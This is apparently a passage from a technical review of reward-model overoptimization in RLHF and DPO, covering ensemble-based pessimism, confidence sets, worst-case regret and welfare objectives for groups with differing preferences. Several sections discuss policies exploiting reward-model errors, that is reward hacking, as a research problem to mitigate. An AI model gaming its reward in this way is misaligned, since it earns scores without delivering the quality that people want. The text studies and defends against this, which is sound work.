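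Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher score still raises true quality, but by less than the score rises. The fall in true quality must therefore come from another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty did not help much in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. DPO has the same problem, even though it does not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

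More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy trained on $M$ comparisons, with a divergence of at most $K$ from the initial policy, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

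where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, showed similarly slow growth. The result suggests letting the policy move further as data accumulate, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Both sets of experiments have a single gold model, so they measure errors in learning one reward and leave out disagreement between people.

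### Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score of each response with a distribution $p$ over its possible rewards. One source for $p$ is an ensemble, a set of reward models that usually share training data but start from different random parameters. An imaginary adversary then chooses another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward low, and pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of divergence from $p$. The *effective reward* is what remains after the adversary's best choice:

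$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

Apart from the signs, this is the problem that KLDPO solves for losses, with $\beta$ in the role of $\tau$. The adversary's best choice is therefore proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and putting it back into the expression gives

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF, with $\tilde r$ as the reward.

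Suppose an ensemble assigns equal probability to rewards of 0 and 2. The table compares the effective reward with a common approximation that subtracts the variance divided by $2\beta$ from the mean, which is exact if $p$ is normal.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −4.00 |

The effective reward approaches the ensemble's mean score (1 here) as $\beta$ grows, and its lowest score (0 here) as $\beta$ shrinks. The formula connects the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, which earlier work had used as separate rules of thumb.

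Hahami and colleagues recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the rest of the distribution. The shortcut is risky when $\beta$ is small, because it can give a value below the ensemble's lowest score, as with the −4 in the table. The exact formula never goes below that score.

The paper also uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary's penalty and the policy's penalty, though it notes that the two values can differ. With a single $\beta$, letting the policy move further from the reference policy also makes the adversary stronger. A developer who wants to let the policy move far but guard only mildly against reward error needs two separate values.

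Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads to $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is 1.43 in the example at $\beta=1$, so it rewards uncertainty. The argument for pessimism is that policy training selects for overrated responses.

A bigger limitation is that an ensemble may miss errors that all its members share. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the formula leaves the inflated scores nearly untouched. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because a response that every model overrates produces the same scores as a response that really is better. They also show that adding correlated models helps little. If errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only as much as averaging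 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones. Finding shared errors requires an outside check, such as fresh human judgements or, in mathematics, a program that verifies answers.

### Reward sets built from the comparisons

The comparisons can also define the set of plausible rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps every reward function that explains the data almost as well as the best fit, and optimises the policy for the least favourable one. It first subtracts each reward's average over some reference behaviour, so that arbitrary zero points do not affect which reward is least favourable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes a similar correction before taking the minimum over an ensemble of DPO policies.

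Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, an extended abstract from the AAMAS conference, measure how well the comparisons pin down each response. For each prompt they draw a graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges carry the number of comparisons $N_{ij}$ between responses $i$ and $j$. The graph's Laplacian matrix $L$ turns any vector of reward errors $v$ into a single number:

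$$v^\top L v=\sum_{i<j}N_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

An error in the reward gap between two responses counts heavily if people compared them often. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this number is below some limit $\rho$ for the fitted reward's error. The plausible rewards therefore form an ellipsoid around the fitted one, wide in the directions with few comparisons. The largest error possible for response $i$ is

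$$\kappa_i=\sqrt{\rho\,(L^{+})_{ii}},$$

where $L^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$. Suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times, B with C four times, and A with C never. The value of $\kappa$ for C is then about twice the value for A or B.

The method subtracts $\kappa_i$ from the reward of each response $i$. By Rafailov and colleagues' formula, the resulting policy can be computed without retraining, by multiplying each response's probability under the trained DPO policy by $e^{-\kappa_i/\beta}$ and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

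The theorem requires that comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, but language-model data seldom meet this condition. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt. Those two responses have the same $\kappa$, which cancels on rescaling, so the method leaves their relative odds unchanged. The paper's language-model experiment replaces $\kappa$ with a score based on the policy's margin, so it does not test the graph-based set.

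*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of reward gaps with a coverage guarantee. For each pair, the method predicts that people will choose A, B, or either. It calibrates these predictions on held-out comparisons so that they miss, for example, at most 2% of choices, which means that at most 10% of pairs can have a miss rate above 20%. If the prediction is A alone, the method therefore keeps only the gaps that give A at least an 80% chance of being chosen. The true gap then lies in the set for at least 90% of pairs, provided that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

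The guarantee introduces a bias towards weaker preferences. Where the prediction is A alone, worst-case training targets an 80% choice rate even if everyone prefers A. Where the prediction is "either", the set contains every possible gap, and training targets a tie. More training prompts would not remove this bias, which Liu and colleagues prove can persist. Noisy choices also widen the set. If annotators agree only 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, missing no more than 2% of choices would require predicting "either" for many pairs, even if the developer knew the average preference exactly.

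### Worst-case regret

Suppose two rewards are plausible. One values response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other values A at 0 and B at 0.2. These are the numbers from the earlier example with two groups, but now only one of the rewards is correct, and the developer doesn't know which. The three ways of being cautious give three different policies, if we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

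- **Lowest reward for each response.** Both responses have a lowest reward of 0, so the developer has no reason to prefer either. This rule combines A's value under one reward with B's value under the other, although the two can't both be correct.
- **Worst-case value.** As in the group example, the lower of the two expected rewards is highest when the policy answers A with probability 1/6.
- **Worst-case regret.** The best policy earns 1 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so a policy that answers A with probability $p$ has regrets of $1-p$ and $0.2p$. The larger of the two is lowest at $p=5/6$.

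The worst-case value policy gives up 0.83 if the first reward is correct, to guard against a loss of at most 0.2 if the second is. Worst-case regret is less pessimistic because it counts only losses that a better choice could have avoided. No policy earns more than 0.2 under the second reward, and minimising worst-case regret does not favour B because of that low maximum. Adding a constant to every response's reward leaves regret unchanged, but rescaling the rewards changes it. If B's reward under the second were 1 instead of 0.2, the best $p$ would be 1/2.

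*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this idea to RLHF. Each user has their own reward function, and the distribution of these functions across the population is uncertain. For each prompt, the ambiguity set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward. The distance between two reward functions is the sum of their absolute differences over all responses.

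This set is simpler than it looks. A policy's average value across users depends only on the users' mean reward, so the set reduces to all mean rewards $s$ whose total absolute difference from the learned reward $\hat r$ is at most $\delta$. The problem is then

$$\min_\pi\;\max_s\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]\Big].$$

The optimisation problem splits into one problem per prompt because each prompt has its own limit $\delta$, and both $\pi$ and the policy it is compared with, $\pi'$, can be set independently for each prompt. The total regret is then the average of the regrets on each prompt. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so the split is only approximate for them.

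For a single prompt, the adversary does best by raising the reward of one response $i$ by the full $\delta$. The policy already gives that response with probability $\pi_i$, so its regret rises by $\delta(1-\pi_i)$. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\max_i\big[\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big]-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

The best policy gives each response other than the top-scoring one a probability of $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its score $\hat r_i$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more responses get a nonzero probability.

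Maximising worst-case value over the same set gives a cruder policy. The adversary lowers the reward of the most likely response by $\delta$, so the policy maximises $\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\delta\max_j\pi_j$. The table shows how often each policy answers A when the learned rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

| $\delta$ | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 92% |
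| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% |

Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy. This supports the regret policy less than it seems to, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response does at least as well as either policy and no hedging is needed. When the ranking is wrong, the regret policy can earn less than the value policy. For example, if A's true reward is 0 and B's is 0.5, which is possible at $\delta=1$, the value policy earns 0.25 and the regret policy earns 0.125.

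The training algorithm modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against each other:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in the paper's main experiments, and score them with the reward model.
2. Compute the policy's probability of each response and rescale these to sum to one within the group.
3. Set $\delta$ in proportion to the policy's divergence from the reference policy, since the reward model is probably less accurate further away.
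4. Add a bonus to each response's score, giving a share of $\delta$ that depends on $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, so a high score raises the share and a high probability lowers it.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted scores.

Most pessimistic methods subtract from uncertain rewards, whereas this one adds to the rewards of strong alternatives that the policy underweights. The rescaling in step 2 departs substantially from the theory. It is needed because the real probability of any long response is so small that $\delta\pi_i$ would otherwise be negligible, but it means that the algorithm in effect hedges only among the sampled responses. In the paper's experiments, a separate reward model still rated the algorithm's responses higher than those from worst-case value training.

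### Ignorance and disagreement between people

Reward models can disagree because the developer has too little data or because people want different things. Researchers call uncertainty from too little data *epistemic*. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, separates it from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the variation in labels that remains however much data the developer collects. Aleatoric uncertainty includes both careless mistakes and real differences in preference.

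Disagreement between reward models has different causes depending on how the developer trained them. Models trained on the same pooled comparisons from different random starts disagree mainly because the data are too limited to settle the reward. In the earlier population, where 80% have a reward gap of +1 and 20% a gap of −5, every model would fit the same gap of +0.35 if given unlimited data. The ensemble would then show no uncertainty, although a fifth of the population strongly disagrees with its ranking. Models trained on separate, well-sampled groups would still disagree because the groups' preferences differ. With small groups, limited data and differing preferences both contribute to the disagreement.

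Confidence sets have the same problem. As comparisons of a pair accumulate, Ahmed and colleagues' set shrinks around the fitted gap of +0.35 and eventually excludes the true mean gap of −0.2. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's $\delta$ would have to stay at 0.55 or more to include the true mean gap, however much data the developer had.

Existing labels often aren't enough to distinguish the two causes of disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, notes that a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that annotators may disagree because the wording is ambiguous, in which case a clarifying question might resolve the disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates how consistency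 varies between annotators separately from the uncertainty in the fitted reward. This helps when some annotators are careless, but it doesn't address disagreement between careful annotators who want opposite things.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures two kinds of uncertainty separately, disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement between annotators, but either one lowers the confidence it assigns to an action. Lowering confidence makes sense if annotators disagree because the task is unclear, but if they disagree because they have different values, it steers the policy away from anything controversial, including responses that some users badly want.

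A distribution of rewards for each response also doesn't record which users hold which view, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out about Siththaranjan and colleagues' method. If half of users value response A at 2 and response B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 2, both responses have the same distribution of rewards. The distributions don't show that the users who dislike A are the ones who want B.

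The right response depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Suppose a detailed answer is worth either 2 or 0, with equal probability, and a plain answer is certain to be worth 0.6. If the detailed answer has the same value for every user but the developer doesn't know that value, its effective reward at $\beta=1$ is 0.57, so the cautious policy gives the plain answer. Collecting more labels would reveal the value for all users, and the expected reward would rise from 0.6 to 1.3, the average of 2 and 0.6.

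If instead half of users value the detailed answer at 2 and the other half at 0, more labels of the same kind would only confirm the split. Giving everyone the plain answer would earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the detailed answer. A policy could average 1.3 only if it could tell which kind of user it was answering. If it can't tell, the developer has to decide how to trade one group's reward against the other's, for example by using the max-min objective.

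## General-utility reinforcement learning and social welfare objectives

Sometimes no ordinary reward can express how a developer wants to trade one group's reward against another's. Suppose group 1 values response A at 1 and response B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. The policy that makes the worse-off group as well off as possible gives each response half the time, so both groups average 0.5. Without a penalty for deviating from the reference policy, no fixed reward makes this policy the only optimal one. If one response has a higher reward, the best policy always gives that response, and if the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good.

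General-utility reinforcement learning gets around this by scoring the policy's behaviour as a whole instead of adding up scores for single responses.

### The occupancy measure

In reinforcement learning, a policy observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a new state. Its *occupancy measure* records how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\lambda^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

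The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one. For a language model that answers once, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. If $\rho(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$, the occupancy measure is $\lambda^\pi(x,y)=\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$.

The expected reward, up to a constant factor, is

$$\langle r,\lambda^\pi\rangle=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\lambda^\pi(s,a),$$

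which is linear in $\lambda$. If one policy earns 0.2 and another earns 0.6, an even mixture of their occupancy measures earns exactly 0.4. General-utility reinforcement learning maximises $F(\lambda^\pi)$, where $F$ can be any function. Three choices matter most for preference learning:

- The reward of the worst-off group is $\min_u\langle r_u,\lambda\rangle$, where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$.
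- The sum of logarithms is $\sum_u\log\langle r_u,\lambda\rangle$. Economists call this objective Nash welfare, because maximising it also maximises the product of the groups' rewards.
- Closeness to the reference policy is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\|\,\lambda_{\text{ref}})$. For one-turn responses this equals the usual RLHF penalty, because both policies face the same prompts and the prompt frequencies cancel.

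All three are concave, meaning that a mixture scores at least as well as the average of its parts. In the example, always giving A and always giving B both leave the worse-off group with 0, but an even mixture gives it 0.5. The third case means that ordinary RLHF, with its penalty, is a general-utility problem, though an unusually easy one.

*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from outside preference learning. A robot with no reward can explore by maximising the entropy of the states it visits, or learn from a demonstration by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state.

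### Why value functions fail

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action. They rely on Bellman's equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. This only works if an action's reward is the same whatever the policy does elsewhere.

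The minimum violates this condition. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has the rewards above. The better response to the first prompt is B if the policy gives A to the second, and A if it gives B. The first prompt therefore has no best response, and its responses have no values, until the rest of the policy is fixed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value function isn't well defined for general utilities, which rules out Q-learning and other methods based on Bellman's equation. The usual RLHF penalty is an exception because it adds a separate term at each step, so a modified Bellman equation still holds.

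A second difference is that the best policy may have to be random (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*). With an ordinary reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### A reward that changes with the policy

Policy gradient methods still work, because they need only the direction in which to adjust the parameters $\theta$. By the chain rule,

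$$\nabla_\theta F(\lambda_\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta\lambda_\theta(s,a).$$

For an ordinary reward, the derivative of $F$ is $r(s,a)$. The gradient of a general utility is therefore the ordinary policy gradient with the derivative of $F$ in place of the reward. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, call this derivative a *pseudo-reward*. The pseudo-reward depends on the current policy, so the training algorithm has to recompute it as the policy changes.

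Suppose the utility is a welfare function $W(R_1,\dots,R_m)$ of the groups' expected rewards $R_u=\langle r_u,\lambda\rangle$. The pseudo-reward is then a weighted sum of the groups' rewards:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\sum_u\frac{\partial W}{\partial R_u}\,r_u(x,y).$$

If the policy gives A 80% of the time, the groups' expected rewards $R$ are 0.8 and 0.2. The derivative of $\log R$ is $1/R$, so under the sum of logarithms the groups have weights of 1.25 and 5. The pseudo-reward is therefore 1.25 for A and 5 for B, and the next update makes B more likely. Once the policy gives A 50% of the time, both weights are 2 and the updates stop. If the developer instead kept the weights fixed at 1.25 and 5 and trained to convergence, the policy would always give B.

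The table compares several welfare functions at the same point.

| Welfare function | Weight on group 1 (reward 0.8) | Weight on group 2 (reward 0.2) | Group 2's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Generalised Gini, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |
| Sum of logarithms | 1.25 | 5 | 80% |
| α-fair, α = 2 | 1.56 | 25 | 94% |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 100% |

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the generalised Gini function, which sorts the groups' rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. A group's weight changes only when its rank changes. The α-fair function sums $R_u^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over the groups, or $\log R_u$ when $\alpha=1$, so each group's weight is $R_u^{-\alpha}$. As $\alpha$ grows, maximising this function approaches maximising the lowest reward. The function ranks policies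 the same way as Xiong and Singh's family of compromises with equal group weights and $\rho=1-\alpha$.

These weights also depend on the zero point of each person's reward, which comparisons don't determine. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which trains cooperating agents, adds a constant to keep the inner expression positive. With a constant of 1, the logarithmic weights in the example would be 0.56 and 0.83, so group 2 would get only 1.5 times the weight of group 1 instead of four times. The choice of constant therefore affects how strongly training favours the worse-off group. One advantage of the sum of logarithms over the minimum is that multiplying one group's rewards by ten doesn't change the policy, because it also divides that group's weight by ten.

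The weights are also sensitive to noise. If group 2's rewards are all 0 or 1, an average of 0.2 estimated from 16 responses has a standard error of 0.1. Within one standard error of that average, the logarithmic weight ranges from 3.3 to 10. Larger batches or a running average would reduce this noise.

MaxMin-RLHF fits the same scheme, although Chakraborty and colleagues present it as an application of an egalitarian rule and don't describe it in terms of general utilities. When one group is strictly worst off, the derivative of the minimum is that group's reward, which is the reward their algorithm trains on. When groups tie for worst off, the minimum has no derivative, but each tied group's reward is a *subgradient* (strictly, a supergradient, because the minimum is concave) that can replace the derivative. MaxMin-RLHF therefore takes approximate subgradient steps on a general utility,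 using proximal policy optimisation instead of a plain gradient step.

The policy in Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm hovers around the optimum instead of settling because subgradient steps of a fixed size keep overshooting the kink in the objective. The standard remedies are to shrink the steps or to average the policies visited, but the algorithm returns the last policy.

### Whose average, and over what

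A welfare function can apply to average rewards or to the reward from each response, and the choice changes which policy is best. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* measures the welfare of expected returns and argues that the alternative, expected welfare, cannot ensure fairness. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when generative AI tools should ask users for more information, instead measures welfare over realised outcomes. The limiting case in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* falls between the two, because it finds the worst-off agent separately for each starting state and then averages over those states.

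The difference appears if we add a response C that both groups value at 0.4 and use the minimum as the welfare function. The two prompts are equally common.

| Policy | Minimum of the overall averages | Average of each prompt's minimum | Average of each response's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to one prompt, B to the other | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B at random for each prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

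MaxMin-RLHF uses the first of these measures. Under it, a policy that serves group 1 badly on every question about one topic still counts as fair if group 1 does well on another topic. The third measure scores the compromise response higher. For one-turn responses, it is an ordinary expected reward in which each response scores $\min_u r_u(x,y)$, so it needs no general utility.

The better measure depends on how someone uses the model. Someone who asks hundreds of varied questions will get something close to the overall average, so the first measure describes their experience reasonably well. But someone who asks a single medical question gets only one response, and if it is unsuitable, it may be little comfort that a different draw would have suited them.

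### Welfare as a worst case over rewards

Maximising a concave welfare function is itself a form of worst-case training. A concave function lies below all its tangents and touches one of them at each point, so it equals the lowest tangent. In symbols, under mild regularity conditions,

$$F(\lambda)=\min_r\big\{\langle r,\lambda\rangle-F^*(r)\big\},\qquad F^*(r)=\min_\lambda\big\{\langle r,\lambda\rangle-F(\lambda)\big\}.$$

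The function $F^*$ is the *Fenchel dual* of $F$. Zhang and colleagues state this identity and use it to compute gradients, and Barakat and colleagues describe later work that uses it to turn general-utility problems into games that standard algorithms can solve. These papers don't relate it to DRO, but substituting the identity into the training problem gives

$$\max_\pi F(\lambda^\pi)=\max_\pi\min_r\big\{\langle r,\lambda^\pi\rangle-F^*(r)\big\}.$$

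This is a worst-case problem over rewards, in which an adversary chooses $r$ to make the policy score poorly but incurs a penalty of $-F^*(r)$. Computing this penalty for a particular utility shows what that utility protects against.

When the welfare objective is the minimum, the adversary can choose only mixtures $\sum_u w_u r_u$ with non-negative weights that sum to one, and there is no penalty for choosing any of them. This is Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO with rewards in place of losses.

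**The sum of logarithms.** For any $R>0$,

$$\log R=\min_{w>0}\{wR-1-\log w\},$$

and the minimum is at $w=1/R$. The adversary can therefore give each group any positive weight, at a price of $-1-\log w_u$. At rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, it chooses 1.25 and 5, the same weights as in the policy gradient.

The function $-\tau\log\big(\frac1m\sum_u e^{-R_u/\tau}\big)$ is a smoothed minimum of the $R_u$. It equals the smallest value, over weights that sum to one, of the weighted average of the $R_u$ plus $\tau$ times the weights' Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. This is KLDPO's formula applied to groups instead of comparisons. With $\tau=0.2$, it gives group 2 in the example about 95% of the weight.

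The Kullback–Leibler penalty in RLHF is equivalent to an adversary adding $h(x,y)$ to each reward, subject to a regularisation term $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{-h/\beta}]$. The adversary's best choice, up to a constant, is $h=-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the reward of responses that training has made more common. Ordinary RLHF is therefore already slightly robust. With $\beta=0.1$, however, if training doubles a response's probability, the adversary lowers its reward by only about 0.07, which may be much less than the reward model's error.

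Conversely, any minimum over a fixed set of linear rewards is concave in $\lambda$, so training for the worst case over an uncertain reward is a general-utility problem. Minimising worst-case regret is also a general-utility problem, with the best achievable value under $r$ subtracted inside the minimum.

However, a welfare function's adversary can only reweight rewards that the developer has already estimated. If the reward model for one group is wrong, every mixture that includes it is wrong too. Like group DRO, maximising the minimum protects only against changes in the mix of groups, not against changes within a group.

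### Convergence for a known utility

The guarantees for general utilities concern whether training finds the policy that maximises $F$. Zhang and colleagues proved the first broad result for concave utilities. $F$ is concave in the occupancy measure but usually not in the policy, because the probability of reaching a later state depends on the product of the probabilities of earlier choices. They solve this by reasoning about occupancy measures while updating the policy, an approach they call *hidden convexity*.

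Let $\lambda_k$ be the current occupancy measure and $\lambda^*$ the best one. Moving a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards $\lambda^*$ closes at least that fraction of the gap in utility, since

$$F\big((1-\epsilon)\lambda_k+\epsilon\lambda^*\big)\ge(1-\epsilon)F(\lambda_k)+\epsilon F(\lambda^*).$$

If nearby occupancy measures come from nearby parameters, some small change in the parameters achieves this move. A gradient step does at least as well, up to an error proportional to $\epsilon^2$. Choosing the best $\epsilon$ at each step leaves a gap of $O(1/k)$ after $k$ updates. The previous bound for plain policy gradient, with an ordinary reward and a policy represented as a table of probabilities, was $O(1/\sqrt k)$. If $F$ is strongly concave (it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), the gap shrinks exponentially.

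Group welfare on its own is never strongly concave when there are many more responses than groups, because it depends on only a few averages and many changes in the policy leave those averages the same. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty on the occupancy measure makes the objective strongly concave.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any continuous concave utility, including the minimum, every first-order stationary point is globally optimal. But their convergence rates require a gradient that changes smoothly, and the minimum has kinks. The sum of logarithms has a similar problem if any group's reward can approach zero, because that group's weight then grows without limit. Adding a constant to all rewards would fix this but change the objective. The smoothed minimum has neither kinks nor unbounded weights.

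The assumption about parameters is more restrictive because it requires a one-to-one correspondence between parameters and occupancy measures. This holds for a table of probabilities if every state has some chance of being the first, but not for a neural network, where many settings of the parameters give the same policy. The paper's experiments used Frozen Lake, a small grid in which an agent must avoid falling through holes.

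Earlier methods computed the pseudo-reward by counting visits to each state and action, which does not work when most states never occur twice. Barakat and colleagues' algorithm, PG-OMA, instead fits a parametric model to the visited states by maximum likelihood. It multiplies this model by the policy's action probabilities to estimate the occupancy measure, and uses the derivative of $F$ at that estimate as the pseudo-reward. It then samples new trajectories and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. With $m$ parameters in the model and $n$ samples, the error in the estimated occupancy measure is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, regardless of the number of states.

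PG-OMA needs about $m\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples to reduce the expected squared gradient to $\varepsilon$. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best utility takes about $m\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples and requires a concave utility and a local version of the one-to-one assumption, which the paper describes as strong. In simulations of learning from demonstrations, counting worked well with 100 states, but PG-OMA clearly outperformed it in larger state spaces, which had up to 10,000 states.

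Welfare objectives largely avoid this estimation problem. The pseudo-reward depends on the occupancy measure only through the groups' average rewards, which the developer can estimate by scoring sampled responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 2,500 independent responses are enough to estimate one group's average with a standard error of 0.01, however many possible responses exist. The methods for large state spaces matter more for objectives such as exploration, which depend on how often the policy visits particular states.

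Lin and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner can accurately evaluate every action without exploring. Their result covers environments whose transition probabilities have a simple linear structure in known features. The proof reduces a concave utility to an ordinary reward using

$$F(\lambda^*)-F(\lambda_k)\le\big\langle\nabla F(\lambda_k),\,\lambda^*-\lambda_k\big\rangle,$$

which holds because a concave function lies below its tangent. The right-hand side is the regret of the current policy under the current pseudo-reward. The algorithm estimates this reward, adds a bonus for actions whose consequences are still uncertain and updates the policy. It needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories if it collects new data at each step. If it reuses old data it needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to an error from restricting the policy to a manageable class. This matches the dependence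 on $\varepsilon$ in comparable results for ordinary rewards.

The theorem does not cover group welfare. Lin and colleagues assume that the utility's derivative for each state and action depends only on how often the policy visits that pair, or at most on a bounded number of pairs. A group's logarithmic weight, $1/R_u$, depends on the whole occupancy measure. They also assume that the utility is smooth and splits into separate terms for each time step, whereas the welfare of total rewards links all the steps. They make the first assumption to avoid computing over every state. Since computing welfare takes only a few averages, an extension to smooth welfare functions looks feasible, but nobody has proved it here.

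### When the utility itself is uncertain

All these results assume that the developer knows the right utility. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\;f_\xi(\lambda_\theta),$$

where $f_\xi$ is a cost, or a utility with its sign reversed, and $\xi$ holds its uncertain parameters. The ambiguity set $\Xi$ might be a ball around an estimate. A set with one element gives ordinary general-utility reinforcement learning. If $\xi$ is a reward function and $f_\xi(\lambda)=-\langle\xi,\lambda\rangle$, the problem is worst-case training over rewards.

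Constrained reinforcement learning is another special case, with $\xi$ as the penalty for violating each constraint. Liu and colleagues use it for safety, but it could also guarantee each group a minimum reward. In the A/B example, suppose group 1 makes up 95% of users. The policy that maximises the average reward while guaranteeing group 2 at least 0.3 answers A 70% of the time. This falls between always answering A, which maximises the average, and answering A half the time. The minimums must be achievable together, so the developer could not guarantee 0.6 to both groups.

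The first algorithm, projected gradient descent-ascent, is for costs that are strongly concave in $\xi$ and convex in $\lambda$. Each round has two stages:

1. Hold the policy fixed and take several gradient steps on $\xi$ to raise the cost, returning to the nearest point of $\Xi$ after each step.
2. Hold $\xi$ fixed and take one gradient step on the policy to lower the cost.

Strong concavity ensures that each policy has a single worst $\xi$, which changes smoothly with the policy. The worst-case cost therefore has a well-behaved gradient, which the second stage approximately follows. Liu and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient measure shrinks as $O(1/\sqrt K)$ over $K$ rounds if sampling errors and first-stage errors vanish. This guarantees an approximate stationary point, which may not be the best policy. The rate looks unnecessarily slow. It comes from letting the step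 size shrink as $1/\sqrt K$, but their theorem allows a constant step size, which gives $O(1/K)$ for the same term.

Without concavity, a policy can have several worst cases, and small changes in the policy can make the worst case jump. The two players may then chase each other in circles. The second algorithm adds quadratic terms that keep both players near their positions at the start of the round, $\theta_k$ and $\xi_k$:

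$$f_\xi(\lambda_\theta)+\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2-\|\xi-\xi_k\|^2\Big).$$

It solves this easier problem by *extragradient* steps. Each one makes a trial move, computes the gradients at the trial point, and then applies those gradients from the original position. For example, on the objective $f=\theta\xi$, whose solution is at zero, simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.5 multiply the distance from the solution by 1.12 each time, so the iterates spiral outwards. Extragradient steps of the same size multiply it by 0.90, even without the quadratic terms.

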